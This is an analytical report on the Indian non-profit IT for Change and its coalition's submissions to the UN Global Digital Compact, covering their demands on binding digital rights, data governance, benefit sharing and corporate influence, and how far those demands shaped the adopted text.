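# IT for Change and the UN Global Digital Compact: submissions, demands and assessment

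## IT for Change, the Compact and the record of submissions

IT for Change is a non-profit organisation in India that works on digital technologies and global justice. From 2022 to 2024 it tried to shape the Global Digital Compact (the Compact), a legally non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that United Nations member states adopted on 22 September 2024. The Compact covers internet access, the digital economy, human rights online, data and artificial intelligence (AI). IT for Change commented on it from the first consultations until after adoption, sometimes in its own name and sometimes through a coalition, the Global Digital Justice Forum (the Forum). The two sets of documents are easy to confuse because the same few people appear behind both.

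### The organisation and the coalition

Anita Gurumurthy, a founding member and executive director of IT for Change, wrote most of the longer pieces on the Compact with Nandini Chami, its deputy director. Two junior colleagues, Viraj Desai and Merrin Muhammed Ashraf, delivered the spoken statements at UN consultations, Desai in 2023 and Ashraf in 2024. *A Note From The Directors*, in IT for Change's annual report for 2023–24, also describes work beyond UN lobbying, including digital services for women farmers and informal workers in three Indian states, an AI model for language teaching, and media work with adolescent girls.

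IT for Change says it co-founded the Global Digital Justice Forum in 2023. The coalition's *Submission of Inputs for the Global Digital Compact*, from the same year, lists 15 members. Some are large, namely Oxfam International and the trade union federation Public Services International. Others are research and campaign groups that follow trade, corporate power or farming, namely Third World Network, the Transnational Institute, ETC Group, Global Policy Forum, the Dutch corporate watchdog SOMO and the Belgian group GRESEA. The rest are the feminist network DAWN, Equidad, Social Watch, Campaign of Campaigns, the Latin American Information Agency, the Just Net Coalition and IT for Change itself. Six other organisations, including Latin American community radio networks, validated the text but were not listed as members.

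### What the Compact is and how states made it

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed a digital compact in September 2021 in the report *Our Common Agenda*. According to the timeline in the United Nations' *An Open, Safe & Secure Digital Future for All*, an online consultation ran from June 2022 to April 2023. In May 2023, Guterres set out a version of the plan in a policy brief, the United Nations' *A Global Digital Compact* (2023). Rwanda and Sweden initially chaired the talks as "co-facilitators", and Zambia later replaced Rwanda.

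Drafting took up most of 2024. The co-facilitators circulated a first text, the Zero Draft, in April and a revision, Rev 1, in May. Rev 2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) is dated 26 June, and negotiators had reached Rev 4 by the end of August. UN negotiators often close a text by a "silence procedure", under which a draft stands unless a state objects before a deadline. In the last weeks, more than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024), and Russia tried to amend the parent document, the Pact for the Future, at the opening of the summit. States still adopted the Pact by consensus, with the Compact as an annex.

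Aishwarya Narayanan, in a policy brief of April 2025 for the South Centre, a Geneva-based intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, lists the Compact's five objectives:

1. close all digital divides and speed up progress on the UN's Sustainable Development Goals;
2. widen inclusion in the digital economy and its benefits;
3. foster an open and safe digital space that respects human rights;
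4. advance responsible, equitable and interoperable governance of data;
5. improve the international governance of AI.

The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* lists commitments and actions under each objective. States also called for new bodies and processes, including a scientific panel on AI, a global dialogue on AI and a working group on data. The opening paragraphs limit the agreement to the "non-military domain".

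None of this is enforceable in court. Narayanan describes the Compact as, at best, a statement of member states' aspirations, and notes that within months of adopting it, some states were uncomfortable repeating its agreed language in later UN resolutions. Companies and civil society groups can endorse the Compact voluntarily, and 315 entities in 93 countries had done so by the end of 2024. The General Assembly is due to review progress in its 2027–28 session. Any demand that IT for Change won in the text would be a political commitment it could cite at the next negotiation. Several of its demands were for binding rules, and the Compact could only have promised to start work on those.

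### The older promise behind the demands

Many of IT for Change's demands refer back to the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), which met in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. The Tunis Agenda, one of its closing documents, provided for two arrangements. The first, the Internet Governance Forum, is an annual meeting where governments, companies, civil society and technical experts discuss internet policy. It has no oversight function and cannot make binding decisions. The second, "enhanced cooperation", was to be a separate process in which governments would take up international public policy questions about the internet.

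The Internet Governance Forum meets every year, but enhanced cooperation has not been put into practice, and two working groups set up under a UN commission to advance it ended without agreement. In a commentary published by the South Centre (2024), four IT for Change staff accuse the United States and its digital corporations of blocking the process and of passing off the Forum as the place where it should happen. Four months later, Gurumurthy and Chami were more guarded in *Global Digital Compact* (2024), an essay for the website Bot Populi, where they attribute to "some commentators" the view that the deadlock suited American interests. Although the deadlock is documented, this explanation for it comes from one side of a long dispute.

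The phrase "equal footing" can confuse first-time readers of these documents because it is used in two ways. The Tunis Agenda calls for governments to act "on an equal footing", which IT for Change takes as support for a process in which every state has a say. The Forum also wants equality among states, but it opposes "equal footing" multistakeholderism, by which it means policymaking that gives companies the same standing as governments. It still wants a strong role for civil society, so it has the awkward task of explaining why some non-state groups should take part and others should not.

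### What IT for Change submitted, and when

In 2022, before there was any draft of the Compact, IT for Change and Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, began the work by holding consultations in Asia and the Pacific, the Middle East and North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, and Latin America and the Caribbean. Almost 100 feminist academics, activists and trade unionists took part. Gurumurthy and Chami's *Charter of Feminist Demands from the Global South* (2023) reduced the discussions to three demands: state and corporate accountability for women's human rights, a new global social contract for the digital transition, and treatment of the internet and data as commons. Their *Global Digital Compact*, a chapter in a report on multilateralism published the same year, called for a broader programme: public money for digital infrastructure in poorer countries, international control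 of core internet resources, a binding regime for data, and a treaty process on digital human rights.

IT for Change's *Consultation on Global Digital Compact* (2023) records that Desai spoke at three UN sessions, on 3 February, 27 March and 8 May. The Forum's written submission is the fullest statement of the coalition's position. It follows the Secretary-General's seven themes, from connecting schools to regulating AI, and adds an eighth chapter on a feminist approach.

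Five IT for Change staff responded to the Secretary-General's May 2023 brief within about a week of its release, in *Pragmatic Deal or Tragic Compromise*, published by Bot Populi. They thought the brief's diagnosis of inequality was sound but its remedies were weak, mainly because it relied on voluntary reform to make large technology companies accountable.

The pace of submissions quickened in 2024. In February, IT for Change (2024) put nine demands to the co-facilitators in a joint statement with the Forum. In March, IT for Change (2024) sent written comments on the Forum's behalf about the planned structure of the text. The April commentary on the Zero Draft, written by four authors, welcomed the proposals for an AI panel and a human rights advisory service but found the draft inadequate on economic concentration, data and democratic control.

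The authorship of the May statement on Rev 1 is unclear. IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024) describes Ashraf as representing IT for Change, but the Global Digital Justice Forum published the text under the coalition's name as *Virtual Consultation on the Global Digital Compact* (2024). IT for Change's July paper, *Global Digital Justice Forum's Input to Rev 2 of Pact for the Future*, sounds like part of the same series but concerns the Compact's parent document, the Pact.

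By August the tone had hardened. In IT for Change's *Input at the Virtual Consultation on Rev. 3* (2024), Ashraf listed five failings on behalf of both organisations: silence on development finance, too little on sustainability, a data section that kept things as they were, evasion of the WSIS mandate, and weak human rights protections. Six days later, Gurumurthy and Chami published an essay on Rev 4 in which they charged that the Compact was sliding back to free-market dogma.

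After the Compact was adopted, Gurumurthy and Chami assessed it differently for different readers. In an October article on Bot Populi, they accepted that the Compact, "with all its imperfections, is here" and discussed how civil society might follow it through. They were harsher in *The Global Digital Compact*, a piece on gender for the communication rights group WACC. They wrote that early drafts had hinted at public finance for digital infrastructure, but that the adopted text relied on the market instead.

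| Date | Author | Text addressed | Type of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Gurumurthy and Chami | The proposal for a Compact | Report chapter |
| 3 February, 27 March and 8 May 2023 | IT for Change | UN consultation, no draft yet | Three spoken statements |
| 2023 | Gurumurthy and Chami, with Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung | UN consultation, no draft yet | Feminist charter |
| 2023 | Global Digital Justice Forum | UN consultation, no draft yet | Written submission |
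| Mid-2023 | Five IT for Change staff, on Bot Populi | Secretary-General's policy brief | Commentary |
| 13 February 2024 | IT for Change and the Forum, jointly | None, ahead of the Zero Draft | Spoken statement |
| 8 March 2024 | The Forum, sent by IT for Change | Structural elements of the Compact | Written input |
| 24 April 2024 | Four IT for Change staff, for the South Centre | Zero Draft | Commentary |
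| 21 May 2024 | Global Digital Justice Forum, delivered by IT for Change | Rev 1 | Spoken statement |
| July 2024 | The Forum, sent by IT for Change | Rev 2 of the Pact for the Future | Written input |
| 22 August 2024 | IT for Change and the Forum, jointly | Rev 3 | Spoken statement |
| 28 August 2024 | Gurumurthy and Chami, on Bot Populi | Rev 4 | Critical essay |
| 14 October 2024 | Gurumurthy and Chami, on Bot Populi | Adopted text | Article on next steps |
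| After adoption, undated | Gurumurthy and Chami, for WACC | Adopted text | Article on gender |

The author column matters for attribution because Forum papers have the agreement of unions and development charities, which IT for Change's essays do not, and the essays use stronger language. Still, the wording of the documents suggests that IT for Change supplied a good part of the coalition's text. One proposal, for a benefit-sharing mechanism for data "akin to the Nagoya Protocol" (a treaty on genetic resources), appears almost word for word in the 2023 chapter by Gurumurthy and Chami, the Forum's submission and the joint statement of February 2024.

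### What it says it achieved

IT for Change's directors make large claims for this work in their note for 2023–24. They write of "shaping agendas, documents, and text" with UN agencies and give the Compact negotiations as their first example. They report that their staff briefed diplomats at the permanent missions in New York, and that delegations from the South "openly voiced their appreciation". *Note From The Directors 2024-25* (2025) claims less, saying only that the organisation, under the Forum's umbrella, "articulated the contours of digital justice" in the negotiations.

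There is no particular reason to doubt the briefings or the compliments, but neither note identifies a paragraph that changed or a delegation that took up an IT for Change proposal.

Rev 1 is the most promising case for influence. In April 2024 the four staff members complained that the Zero Draft ignored the concentration of power in the digital economy, and they called for a Compact grounded in the right to development, which the UN declared in 1986. In May the Forum credited Rev 1 with adding both ideas to the preamble. This sequence is consistent with influence, but equally consistent with other explanations. Narayanan lists the right to development among the historical points of disagreement in the talks, alongside technology transfer, intellectual property and preferential finance for developing countries. She also reports that developing countries as a group wanted digital governance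 centred on the UN, which is close to the Forum's position. On market power, the April commentary quotes a 2023 paper in which Correa and colleagues already wanted the Compact to encourage antitrust rules. The commentary also links to a statement by the Group of 77, the developing countries' bloc at the UN. IT for Change was supporting positions that governments and their advisers already held.

The language on finance raises the same problem. In Rev 1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the second paragraph refers to "many countries" with pressing development needs. Rev 2 refers to "in particular developing countries" and adds a sentence saying that closing digital divides will require "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation", UN language for money, technology and skills. The adopted paragraph keeps the mention of developing countries but drops that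 sentence. IT for Change had pressed for public finance since 2023, but so had others. The South Centre's *Comments to the Global Digital Compact Third Revision* (2024) asked for "sustained financing" and a multilateral mechanism in the same month as the Forum's statement on Rev 3. If IT for Change took credit for the added sentence, it would also have to explain why its influence failed to keep the sentence in the adopted text.

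IT for Change sometimes got an outcome it wanted with help from people who had different aims. The 2023 policy brief proposed a Digital Cooperation Forum to follow up the Compact. IT for Change objected that the forum would repeat the faults of the Internet Governance Forum and let big companies set the agenda. The UN abandoned the idea. DFRLab's *a brave new reality after the UN's Global Digital Compact* (2024) attributes this to a lack of support from member states and the wider internet community, and treats the proposal as an attempt to centralise digital governance in the UN. Anyone who opposed the forum because it would centralise governance would have had little sympathy for the stronger intergovernmental process that IT for Change wanted.

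The Forum may still have influenced the Compact through the delegations. A diplomat who attended a briefing could have repeated an argument or a phrase from it in a closed session, and the public drafts would not show where it came from. Establishing this would require a delegation's written amendment that reused the Forum's wording, or confirmation from a negotiator.

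## Binding digital rights and control over data

UN bodies usually start from the principle that people have the same rights online as offline. The Global Digital Justice Forum accepted the values behind this principle but considered it too simple. In its 2023 submission, it argued that governments and companies can now harm people, including those who have never been online, through data about groups.

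### The case for new rights

Privacy law mostly protects identifiable individuals. Its usual tests are whether a person consented to the use of their data and whether anyone could identify them from a supposedly anonymous record. A welfare office could meet both requirements and still do harm if it found from anonymised records that false claims were common in one district, and then delayed every claim from there. Honest families would lose their payments although nobody had identified them or misused their personal details. The Forum listed the denial of welfare to people entitled to it and the scoring of vulnerable borrowers as harms of this kind. It also considered consent a weak safeguard because companies design their services to nudge people into agreeing.

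Gurumurthy and Chami describe a similar problem for women in their 2023 feminist charter, *A Global Digital Compact for Gender Equality*. They write that the world's poorest women and girls lost support when governments moved welfare and emergency cash payments online during the COVID-19 pandemic. They wanted a human rights framework that went beyond remedies for individuals.

The Forum proposed a new class of data rights:

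- access to data, and the right to be forgotten;
- an explanation of automated decisions and a way to contest them, which the Forum spelled out for content moderation and for the workplace;
- the right to be represented in digital systems, or not to be;
- a say in decisions about new uses of data;
- protection from discrimination through data, including the wrongful loss of public benefits;
- for workers, freedom from disproportionate surveillance, union access to algorithms, and a duty on employers to negotiate before they introduce surveillance tools;
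- for communities, a collective right to govern their data and benefit from it.

European data protection law already contains versions of the first two, so the collective right departs most from existing law. It is also the hardest to apply, because someone has to speak for the community and its members may disagree. If village elders let a company record a local language and half the speakers object, a collective right does not determine whose wishes count.

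### What "binding" would have meant

In their joint statement of February, IT for Change's *Statement to the Co-Facilitators of the Global Digital Compact Process* (2024), the two organisations asked states to begin a treaty process on digital human rights. They also wanted a binding global regime for data that would cover its economic uses as well as privacy. Unlike the Compact, a treaty obliges the states that ratify it to bring their laws into line with it.

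The Forum had sketched some of the contents in 2023, including "no-go areas" where nobody could trade in data, a right to encryption, and freedom from commercial surveillance. It also hoped to use the UN Convention on the Right to Development, then under negotiation, to make a breach of a people's data sovereignty a violation of their right to development. Governments would bring their national privacy laws into line with Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty. Enforcement is vague. The February statement names no court or complaints procedure, and it is unclear what a community would have to prove to show a breach of its data sovereignty.

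In March, IT for Change's *Written Input to the Structural Elements of the Global Digital Compact* asked negotiators to make global equity, justice and well-being the overarching goals.

By April 2024, four IT for Change staff had lowered their expectations. In their South Centre commentary on the Zero Draft, they conceded that a binding agreement on new rights in data and AI was unlikely soon and that any UN process would probably be slow. They therefore welcomed as "concrete and constructive" the proposed UN Digital Human Rights Advisory Service, which would give governments and companies practical guidance. The service might help a ministry that wants to draft a good law, but it would do much less for people whose government doesn't want one, since governments can ignore advice.

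In their August essay for Bot Populi on Rev 4, Gurumurthy and Chami again called for a binding global framework of digital rights, and conceded that this meant starting over.

### Who gains when data crosses borders

IT for Change bases its position on data on how data becomes valuable. Data on one person's bus journeys is worth little to anyone else, but a company can build a transport service from data on a whole city's journeys. In *Why a cross-track approach is necessary to steer the work*, a paper for a UN working group on data, Gurumurthy (2026) describes data as an outcome of social relations that becomes valuable through aggregation and reuse. The feminist charter gives the first claim on aggregated data to "source communities", the people from whose interactions and territories it came. If a city's residents and a company both contributed to the value of the data, the residents have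 a good argument for a share, but putting their claim ahead of the company's requires a further argument.

The argument continues that free data flows send this value to firms in a few countries. The South Centre commentary cites figures from UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, that attribute about 90 per cent of the market capitalisation of the world's largest digital platforms to the United States and China. It argues that developing countries that open their borders to data while this concentration lasts will remain suppliers of raw data and buyers of finished digital products.

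Market capitalisation shows where the successful companies are, but not how much of their worth comes from data collected abroad. In the Bot Populi essay, Gurumurthy and Chami note that there is no globally accepted way to value data, which leaves poorer countries without a basis for claiming a fair share. The lack of an accepted method also makes it hard to say how large the loss is. They also quote UNCTAD's warning that access to data is necessary but "not sufficient" to benefit from it. This applies to data kept at home too, because a country with no computing capacity or trained staff gains little from it. That is one reason IT for Change attached demands for public finance to its demands on data.

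From these premises the Forum concluded that every state should be free to set its own rules on data: "Data sovereignty is development sovereignty." This position does not require a country to keep all its data inside its borders. In their essay on Rev 4, Gurumurthy and Chami wanted each country to decide, sector by sector, which cross-border flows serve its interests.

The Forum also wanted source communities to receive part of the gains. Its model was the Nagoya Protocol, under which countries control access to their genetic resources and can require a fair share of the benefits from their use. The proposed counterpart would have covered only "global data public goods", such as the shared health and food datasets that UN bodies were creating. For data held by private platforms, the Forum relied on governments to impose data-sharing duties on dominant companies and distribute the value to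 the communities concerned. It pointed to a working example, a Māori licence for language data, which requires anyone who builds a product from the community's recordings to make it available for the community's use and return it to the common pool.

The two conclusions can conflict. A state free to set its own rules can also keep the gains or sell access to data over a community's objections. The Forum described the right of peoples to govern their data as "an extension" of the state's right and duty to develop its people, so in practice a community would have to make its claim through its government. In the feminist charter, which appeared the same year, Gurumurthy and Chami wanted to move away from state-centred territorial sovereignty towards "a broader people's sovereignty". The difference matters a great deal to an indigenous group in dispute with its own government.

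### Shared formats and shared rules

In the Bot Populi essay on Rev 4, Gurumurthy and Chami accuse the negotiators of confusing technical interoperability with data governance. They accept technical interoperability, meaning common formats and protocols, as necessary and useful. They object to extending the idea to data governance, where it means that countries align their laws, oversight bodies and enforcement. Two hospitals, for example, can agree to record blood tests in the same format so that their computers can exchange them, but whether either hospital may send the results to a company abroad, and who profits if it does, are separate questions.

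They feared that alignment would leave consumer and privacy protection at the lowest common denominator. They also cited critics who fear that African countries will harm home-grown approaches by copying the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, one of the stricter privacy laws. Although the first complaint is about weak standards and the second about strict ones, in both cases a country adopts rules that others wrote, and those rules deal with privacy but not with who earns money from the data.

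The essay uses an example from genetics, adapted from an article by Nithin Ramakrishnan for Third World Network, a member of the Forum. A company that wants a plant sample from another country may have to meet the Nagoya Protocol's conditions. But a researcher may already have uploaded the plant's genetic sequence to the International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration, a network of global databases. According to the August 2024 essay, anyone could use these databases freely and anonymously, and they accepted sequences without background checks on submitters. A company could therefore download the sequence, use synthetic biology to develop a product from it, and patent the result without ever handling the plant, and the country of origin might never find out.

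The example suits Gurumurthy and Chami's purpose well because the databases exchange data exactly as designed, and this exchange lets users get around a rule that states had already agreed on. Making the systems more compatible would make that happen faster. But they name no product or patent, so the example shows a loophole but not how much any country has lost through it. They also acknowledge the open policy's aim, which was a respectable one, to make basic sequence data available to every scientist. Tighter controls would hinder university researchers as well as drug companies.

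The example also does not carry over easily to other kinds of data. A database could require submitters to record where a plant sample came from, but a dataset of online purchases may come from people in fifty countries, each of whom belongs to several communities. The South Centre commentary criticized the Zero Draft for overlooking the problem of "overlapping data communities", but the Forum's own proposal for benefit sharing does not solve it either.

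By January 2026, Gurumurthy was calling the middle position "bounded openness". Systems would remain technically compatible, but laws would limit the purposes for which people could reuse the data and require some of its value to return to the public. Gurumurthy cites the African Union's data policy framework as a model because it supports regional data flows while respecting national sovereignty. The proposal is more useful to a negotiator than the 2024 criticism, which was clearer about what to reject than about what to adopt.

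### Trade and the risk of state control

Technology companies see cross-border data flows differently. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024) welcomed the adopted text's plan for a dialogue on "trusted" flows and called the movement of data critical to international trade. According to Gurumurthy, several participants in the UN working group took similar positions. Canada supported strong protection of personal data but warned against rules that force companies to store data locally. The International Chamber of Commerce said data can circulate once countries align their data protection laws.

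There is also a development argument for common rules. A firm that sells software in thirty countries has to comply with thirty sets of rules if each country writes its own. A large American platform can afford the lawyers, but a small exporter in Ghana may not. Gurumurthy replies that most existing measures on data flows have served the expansion of dominant companies, with little regard for who captures the value. That may well be true, but the small exporter would still face the cost of compliance, which Gurumurthy and Chami do not weigh in their essay on Rev 4.

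A more troubling objection is that a government could use data sovereignty to justify watching and controlling its own citizens. A participant in IT for Change's own consultations raised a similar worry. The participant, who was from Asia and the Pacific and is quoted in the feminist charter, said that when national governments had regulated large technology companies, they had done so to extend state control of the economy, not to protect citizens' rights. The 2026 paper shows how easily governments and rights groups can adopt the same language. To support the idea that societies hold collective rights over data, Gurumurthy cites both Iran, whose government has repeatedly cut off its citizens' internet access, and the digital rights group Derechos Digitales.

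The Forum's partial answer included a right to encryption. It asked states to recognise that mandatory general client-side scanning, in which software on a person's device checks messages before they are encrypted, is a disproportionate invasion of privacy. It wanted welfare targeting to meet tests of necessity, proportionality and legitimacy, and it called for a ban on intrusive profiling of vulnerable people. It also proposed separating the regulators who protect personal data from the bodies that manage shared data pools, so that the same officials would not both promote and police the use of data.

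These are sensible limits, and a state that observed them would have much less room to abuse its control over data. But a government can claim sovereignty over data at once by passing a law, while the international safeguards depended on a binding framework that IT for Change's staff had themselves called unlikely in the near future. Until that framework exists, the people who most need protection from their state have to rely on that state's courts and constitution.

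### What the adopted text contains

The compact's wording on data moved towards the approach that IT for Change opposed. The Zero Draft set the objective of "equitable international data governance", and negotiators added "responsible" in Rev 1. The adopted objective also includes "interoperable". The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data reports that states committed to "promote and support interoperability between national, regional and international data policy frameworks", which means making policies compatible as well as file formats.

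Early United Nations proposals for the Compact were more ambitious, inviting countries to consider a declaration on data rights and to seek common principles through a possible Global Data Compact. The adopted text instead provides for a working group to discuss data governance. IT for Change and the Forum continued to promote the earlier idea. IT for Change's *Full List of Events* includes an official side event in New York on 21 September 2024, the day before states adopted the Compact, called "The Global Data Compact We Need". Its co-hosts included the governments of Colombia and Portugal, UNCTAD and the UN human rights office. In October, Gurumurthy and Chami's article for Bot Populi called for founding principles for an international framework on data governance for development, to which the working group could contribute.

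Gurumurthy and Chami criticise the human rights section for focusing on protecting users over the life cycle of digital technologies, which leaves out the economic arrangements that the Forum's new rights were meant to reach. CCIA regretted that negotiators had weakened the language on internet shutdowns and human rights. Industry and the Forum agreed on little about data flows, but weaker limits on what governments may do to their citizens online were a loss for both.

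Gurumurthy and Chami accused the Compact's drafters of "add and stir" politics on gender, meaning inserting women into a policy without changing it. They acknowledge that the adopted text makes gender equality a core principle. It also covers digital training, science education, women's entrepreneurship, sexual and gender-based violence, and the barriers that keep women offline. Gurumurthy and Chami concede that these provisions echo what feminist digital rights activists have asked for for more than 20 years.

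They object that the text calls on states to counter violence against women but places no liability on the platforms that profit from misogynistic content. They also object that it asks companies for transparency so that users can give informed consent, although a few firms dominate the market and users have little real choice, and that it does not mention non-binary people.

In the feminist charter, Gurumurthy and Chami asked for women to have an equal right to manage community data and to receive a fair share of its benefits. They also asked for half of the value from the digital economy to reach the poorer half of the population, nationally and globally, by 2030. The adopted provisions fall far short of those aims, but the "add and stir" label is too dismissive. A woman who cannot afford a connection gains something from a commitment to affordable access, even if the digital economy stays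 as it is. The criticism is strongest on violence, where the text mentions the harm but not the companies that profit from it.

### The working group in 2026

The UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development set up the working group that the Compact requested. According to UNCTAD's *7th meeting of the UN CSTD multi-stakeholder working group on data governance*, the commission's bureau decided in March 2025 that the group would have 27 state and 27 non-state members. Gurumurthy is a member, as IT for Change notes in its summary of the January 2026 paper. The group works on principles of data governance, interoperability between data systems, benefit sharing, and safe and trusted data flows.

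The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, a network that promotes the use of data for development, considered the group a significant achievement. It argued that states had given a named UN body a task and a deadline in a document with few specifics. IT for Change also gained, because benefit sharing is now one of the group's four official subjects. However, the mandate also covers interoperability and data flows, and the members have to reconcile these with benefit sharing.

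The group has produced a first draft of its progress report. In a brief for its members, the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data recommends technical interoperability that preserves each country's freedom to regulate, and warns that uniform rules for data flows could deepen inequality. It also supports data trusts and cooperatives through which communities could negotiate access to their data. These positions are close to IT for Change's, although the Partnership had been far more positive about the Compact.

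The report is for the General Assembly's 81st session, which opened in September 2026. The group was due to hold its sixth meeting in June, according to UNCTAD, and its seventh on 8 and 9 September. A UN timetable lists an eighth for 4 and 5 November, several weeks into the session.

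## Corporate influence and who should make digital rules

IT for Change does not trust large technology companies to help write the rules it wants on data and rights. It accepts that companies, civil society and technical experts should take part in multistakeholder governance, but not that companies should be on an "equal footing" with governments. It prefers that governments decide public policy after consulting everyone else, with civil society having a strong voice in the consultation.

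### The case against equal footing

Conflict of interest is the simplest part of the argument. An advertising company earns less under a strict privacy rule, so it has a reason to argue for a weak one whatever the public prefers. Five IT for Change staff, replying on Bot Populi to the Secretary-General's 2023 policy brief, call it "an indisputable fact" that Big Tech writes the rules that govern it.

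They also doubt that discussion alone can produce a good rule. They borrow the scholar Michael Gurstein's jibe that the public interest emerges "magically" once each participant has pursued its own stake. Suppose the UN held a meeting about people who label data for AI systems. The workers want a minimum wage, the contractors want to keep their clients, and the clients want low prices. They could all speak for a day without resolving the conflict. Someone would then have to choose, and if no procedure determines who, whoever can pay staff to attend every session and draft the text has the advantage. In their essay on Rev 4, also on Bot Populi, Gurumurthy and Chami ask for a "defined institutional mechanism" that would weigh competing interests and be accountable for the result.

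Gurumurthy and Chami write that powerful countries and large companies dominated global multistakeholder initiatives on digital policy. They cite Mary Ann Manahan and Madhuresh Kumar, who counted more than 21 such initiatives since the turn of the millennium. The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Zero draft of the WSIS+20 Outcome Document* (2025), a set of comments on the 20-year review of WSIS, reports that the private sector made up 40 per cent of the attendance at that year's UN conference on development finance in Seville. Neither number is strong evidence of corporate influence, because a count of initiatives does not show what companies changed in them, and governments had agreed the Seville outcome text in New York before the conference opened. A better test would be to follow one rule through its drafts and see whether a company's amendment weakened it, but neither IT for Change nor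 the Forum does this here.

Their remedy is to define each group's role issue by issue. Engineers might lead on a routing protocol, for example, while technology companies would have a much smaller part in deciding how they are taxed. Both organisations cite the closing statement of NETmundial, a 2014 conference on internet governance in Brazil, which called for roles to be interpreted flexibly according to the issue under discussion. Both insert the word "only" in brackets when they quote this sentence, which makes a call for flexibility read more like a restriction. Neither explains who would decide which groups are relevant to an issue, though that decision could matter more than the meeting itself.

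The same question applies to civil society, since nobody elected the Forum's members either. The Forum wants multistakeholder meetings to be a safe space where people's movements can challenge powerful companies and states. Unlike a company, which speaks for its shareholders, a farmers' movement speaks for people who bear the harm. That is a good reason to listen to the movement, but it does not show that a particular organisation speaks for the farmers.

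### The labour comparison

In the 2023 brief, Guterres cited several precedents for the proposed Digital Cooperation Forum, which would have brought together states, companies and civil society. One was the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency in which employers and workers take part alongside governments.

The five staff members thought the comparison was wrong. In the ILO, they argued, fixed rules determine how workers' and employers' representatives get their seats, and long-established labour rights limit what anyone can bargain away. The proposed forum had no such rules or charter. They also could not tell how it would choose its priorities, or whether it was meant to be the long-delayed enhanced cooperation process. Under the brief, small firms and start-ups would have a place through representative bodies, and the staff asked how that could offset the power of big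 corporations to set the agenda.

The ILO's procedure supports them on the first point. Each country sends two government delegates, one employers' delegate and one workers' delegate to the annual conference, and the government must choose the employers' and workers' delegates in agreement with the most representative organisations on each side. An employers' delegate therefore has an identifiable constituency and faces a workers' delegate with an equal vote.

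But the ILO is a poor precedent for limiting corporate influence. Its employers' delegates vote on binding treaties, which is more power than companies would have had in the Digital Cooperation Forum. The model would also be hard to copy, because digital policy does not divide neatly into two sides. A shop that sells through an online marketplace may be both the marketplace's customer and its competitor, and no union represents everyone whose data a company holds.

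### What companies owe people abroad

IT for Change's other complaint about corporate power concerns accountability for harm. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights in 2011. Under these principles, states have a duty to protect people from abuse by companies, companies have a responsibility to respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies should look for harm in their operations and supply chains, prevent it and make amends, but no international body can punish a company that ignores the principles.

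Guterres's brief relied on them to deal with harmful acts online. The five staff members objected to their "lack of teeth". They also found it odd that Guterres had judged self-regulation insufficient and then recommended reforming platforms along the lines of a non-binding UNESCO model.

Gurumurthy and Chami write that people in India, Kenya, the Philippines and Mexico label data and moderate content in near-sweatshop conditions, in supply chains that serve companies such as Meta and OpenAI. Kenya's government can inspect a contractor in Nairobi, but it has much less power over a client in California that sets the price and the deadline and can move the work elsewhere if Kenya raises its standards. IT for Change therefore wants states to have duties covering their companies' conduct abroad. The Guiding Principles allow for this, but human rights law does not generally require states to regulate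 what their companies do in other countries.

Such duties would close a gap, but they would depend heavily on the United States, which is home to many of the companies concerned and gains from their success. They would also let American or European authorities judge working conditions in Kenya, which is awkward for a coalition that wants every country to set its own digital rules.

By October 2025 the Forum was asking for "global enforcement" of the same Guiding Principles, "without dilution, exception or selective application". This demand fits the earlier criticism if the aim is to turn the principles into law. The Forum did not say who would enforce them.

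IT for Change welcomed a new principle in Rev 1, the United Nations' May 2024 draft of the Compact, that widening access to the digital economy requires "tackling existing concentrations" of technology and market power. However, the draft's digital economy commitments covered matters such as start-ups, technology transfer and cybersecurity, and none clearly put the principle into practice.

### The engineers' objection

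On 1 July 2024, nearly 40 people, most of them engineers, made a very different case to Guterres and the UN technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in *An Open Letter to the United Nations* (Appelquist, Baron, Beeman and colleagues, 2024). The signatories included Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. They signed as individuals, although Digital Watch's *Internet bodies warn against perceived UN centralised internet governance plan* reported that the main technical standards bodies had signed. The article identified Rev 2, the draft of 26 June, as the letter's target.

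The internet consists of separate networks that each join for their own reasons, so it has no centre of control, and the engineers consider this essential. Voluntary standards bodies that are open to anyone and decide by consensus developed the technical rules. The engineers credit this method with bringing communication, education and commerce to most of the world's population. They argue that imposing a hierarchy on technical matters would erode the internet's architecture, and that some proposals for the Compact could "be read to mandate more centralized governance". They also complain that states were negotiating among themselves and that technical experts had only weak ways to take part.

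The signatories accept that technical design cannot by itself deal with abuse, misinformation or inequality, and that governments have to be involved. The letter's weak point is that it quotes no passage from the draft. Writing in *Internet Governance*, one signatory, Carpenter, did point to a passage on support for member states to develop national data governance frameworks, and warned that in some countries this might run counter to human rights.

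Konstantinos Komaitis, an internet governance specialist at the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, also signed. He had made a more detailed case in April in *The GDC zero draft* (Komaitis, 2024), where he counted five new bodies, funds or processes in the Zero Draft. They would need money that few countries could provide and would stretch civil society groups that already struggled to follow UN meetings. He also noticed that the draft called for a "universal, free and secure" internet but omitted "open", "global" and "interoperable", the words associated with a network free of top-down control. China, which favours state control of national internets, had long been comfortable with the words the draft used.

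After the Compact was adopted, Komaitis wrote in the DFRLab analysis that non-government speakers at the consultations had two minutes each, and that the co-facilitators once closed a session while people were still waiting to speak. At UN headquarters in New York, a civil society group must partner with a member state to hold an event, while in Geneva these groups can generally submit papers and make statements. Komaitis also thought that China had used its coordination with the Group of 77 developing countries to promote a state-led model.

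A serious difficulty for IT for Change is that if governments take more of the decisions in New York, companies may lose influence, but so may the unions, feminist groups and community radio networks it wants to include. A large company can still lobby its own government at home, which a small campaign group in a repressive country cannot safely do.

But Komaitis does more than defend industry. The April article criticises the Zero Draft for relying on private companies to connect poor areas and for ignoring community-run networks, a complaint that IT for Change shares.

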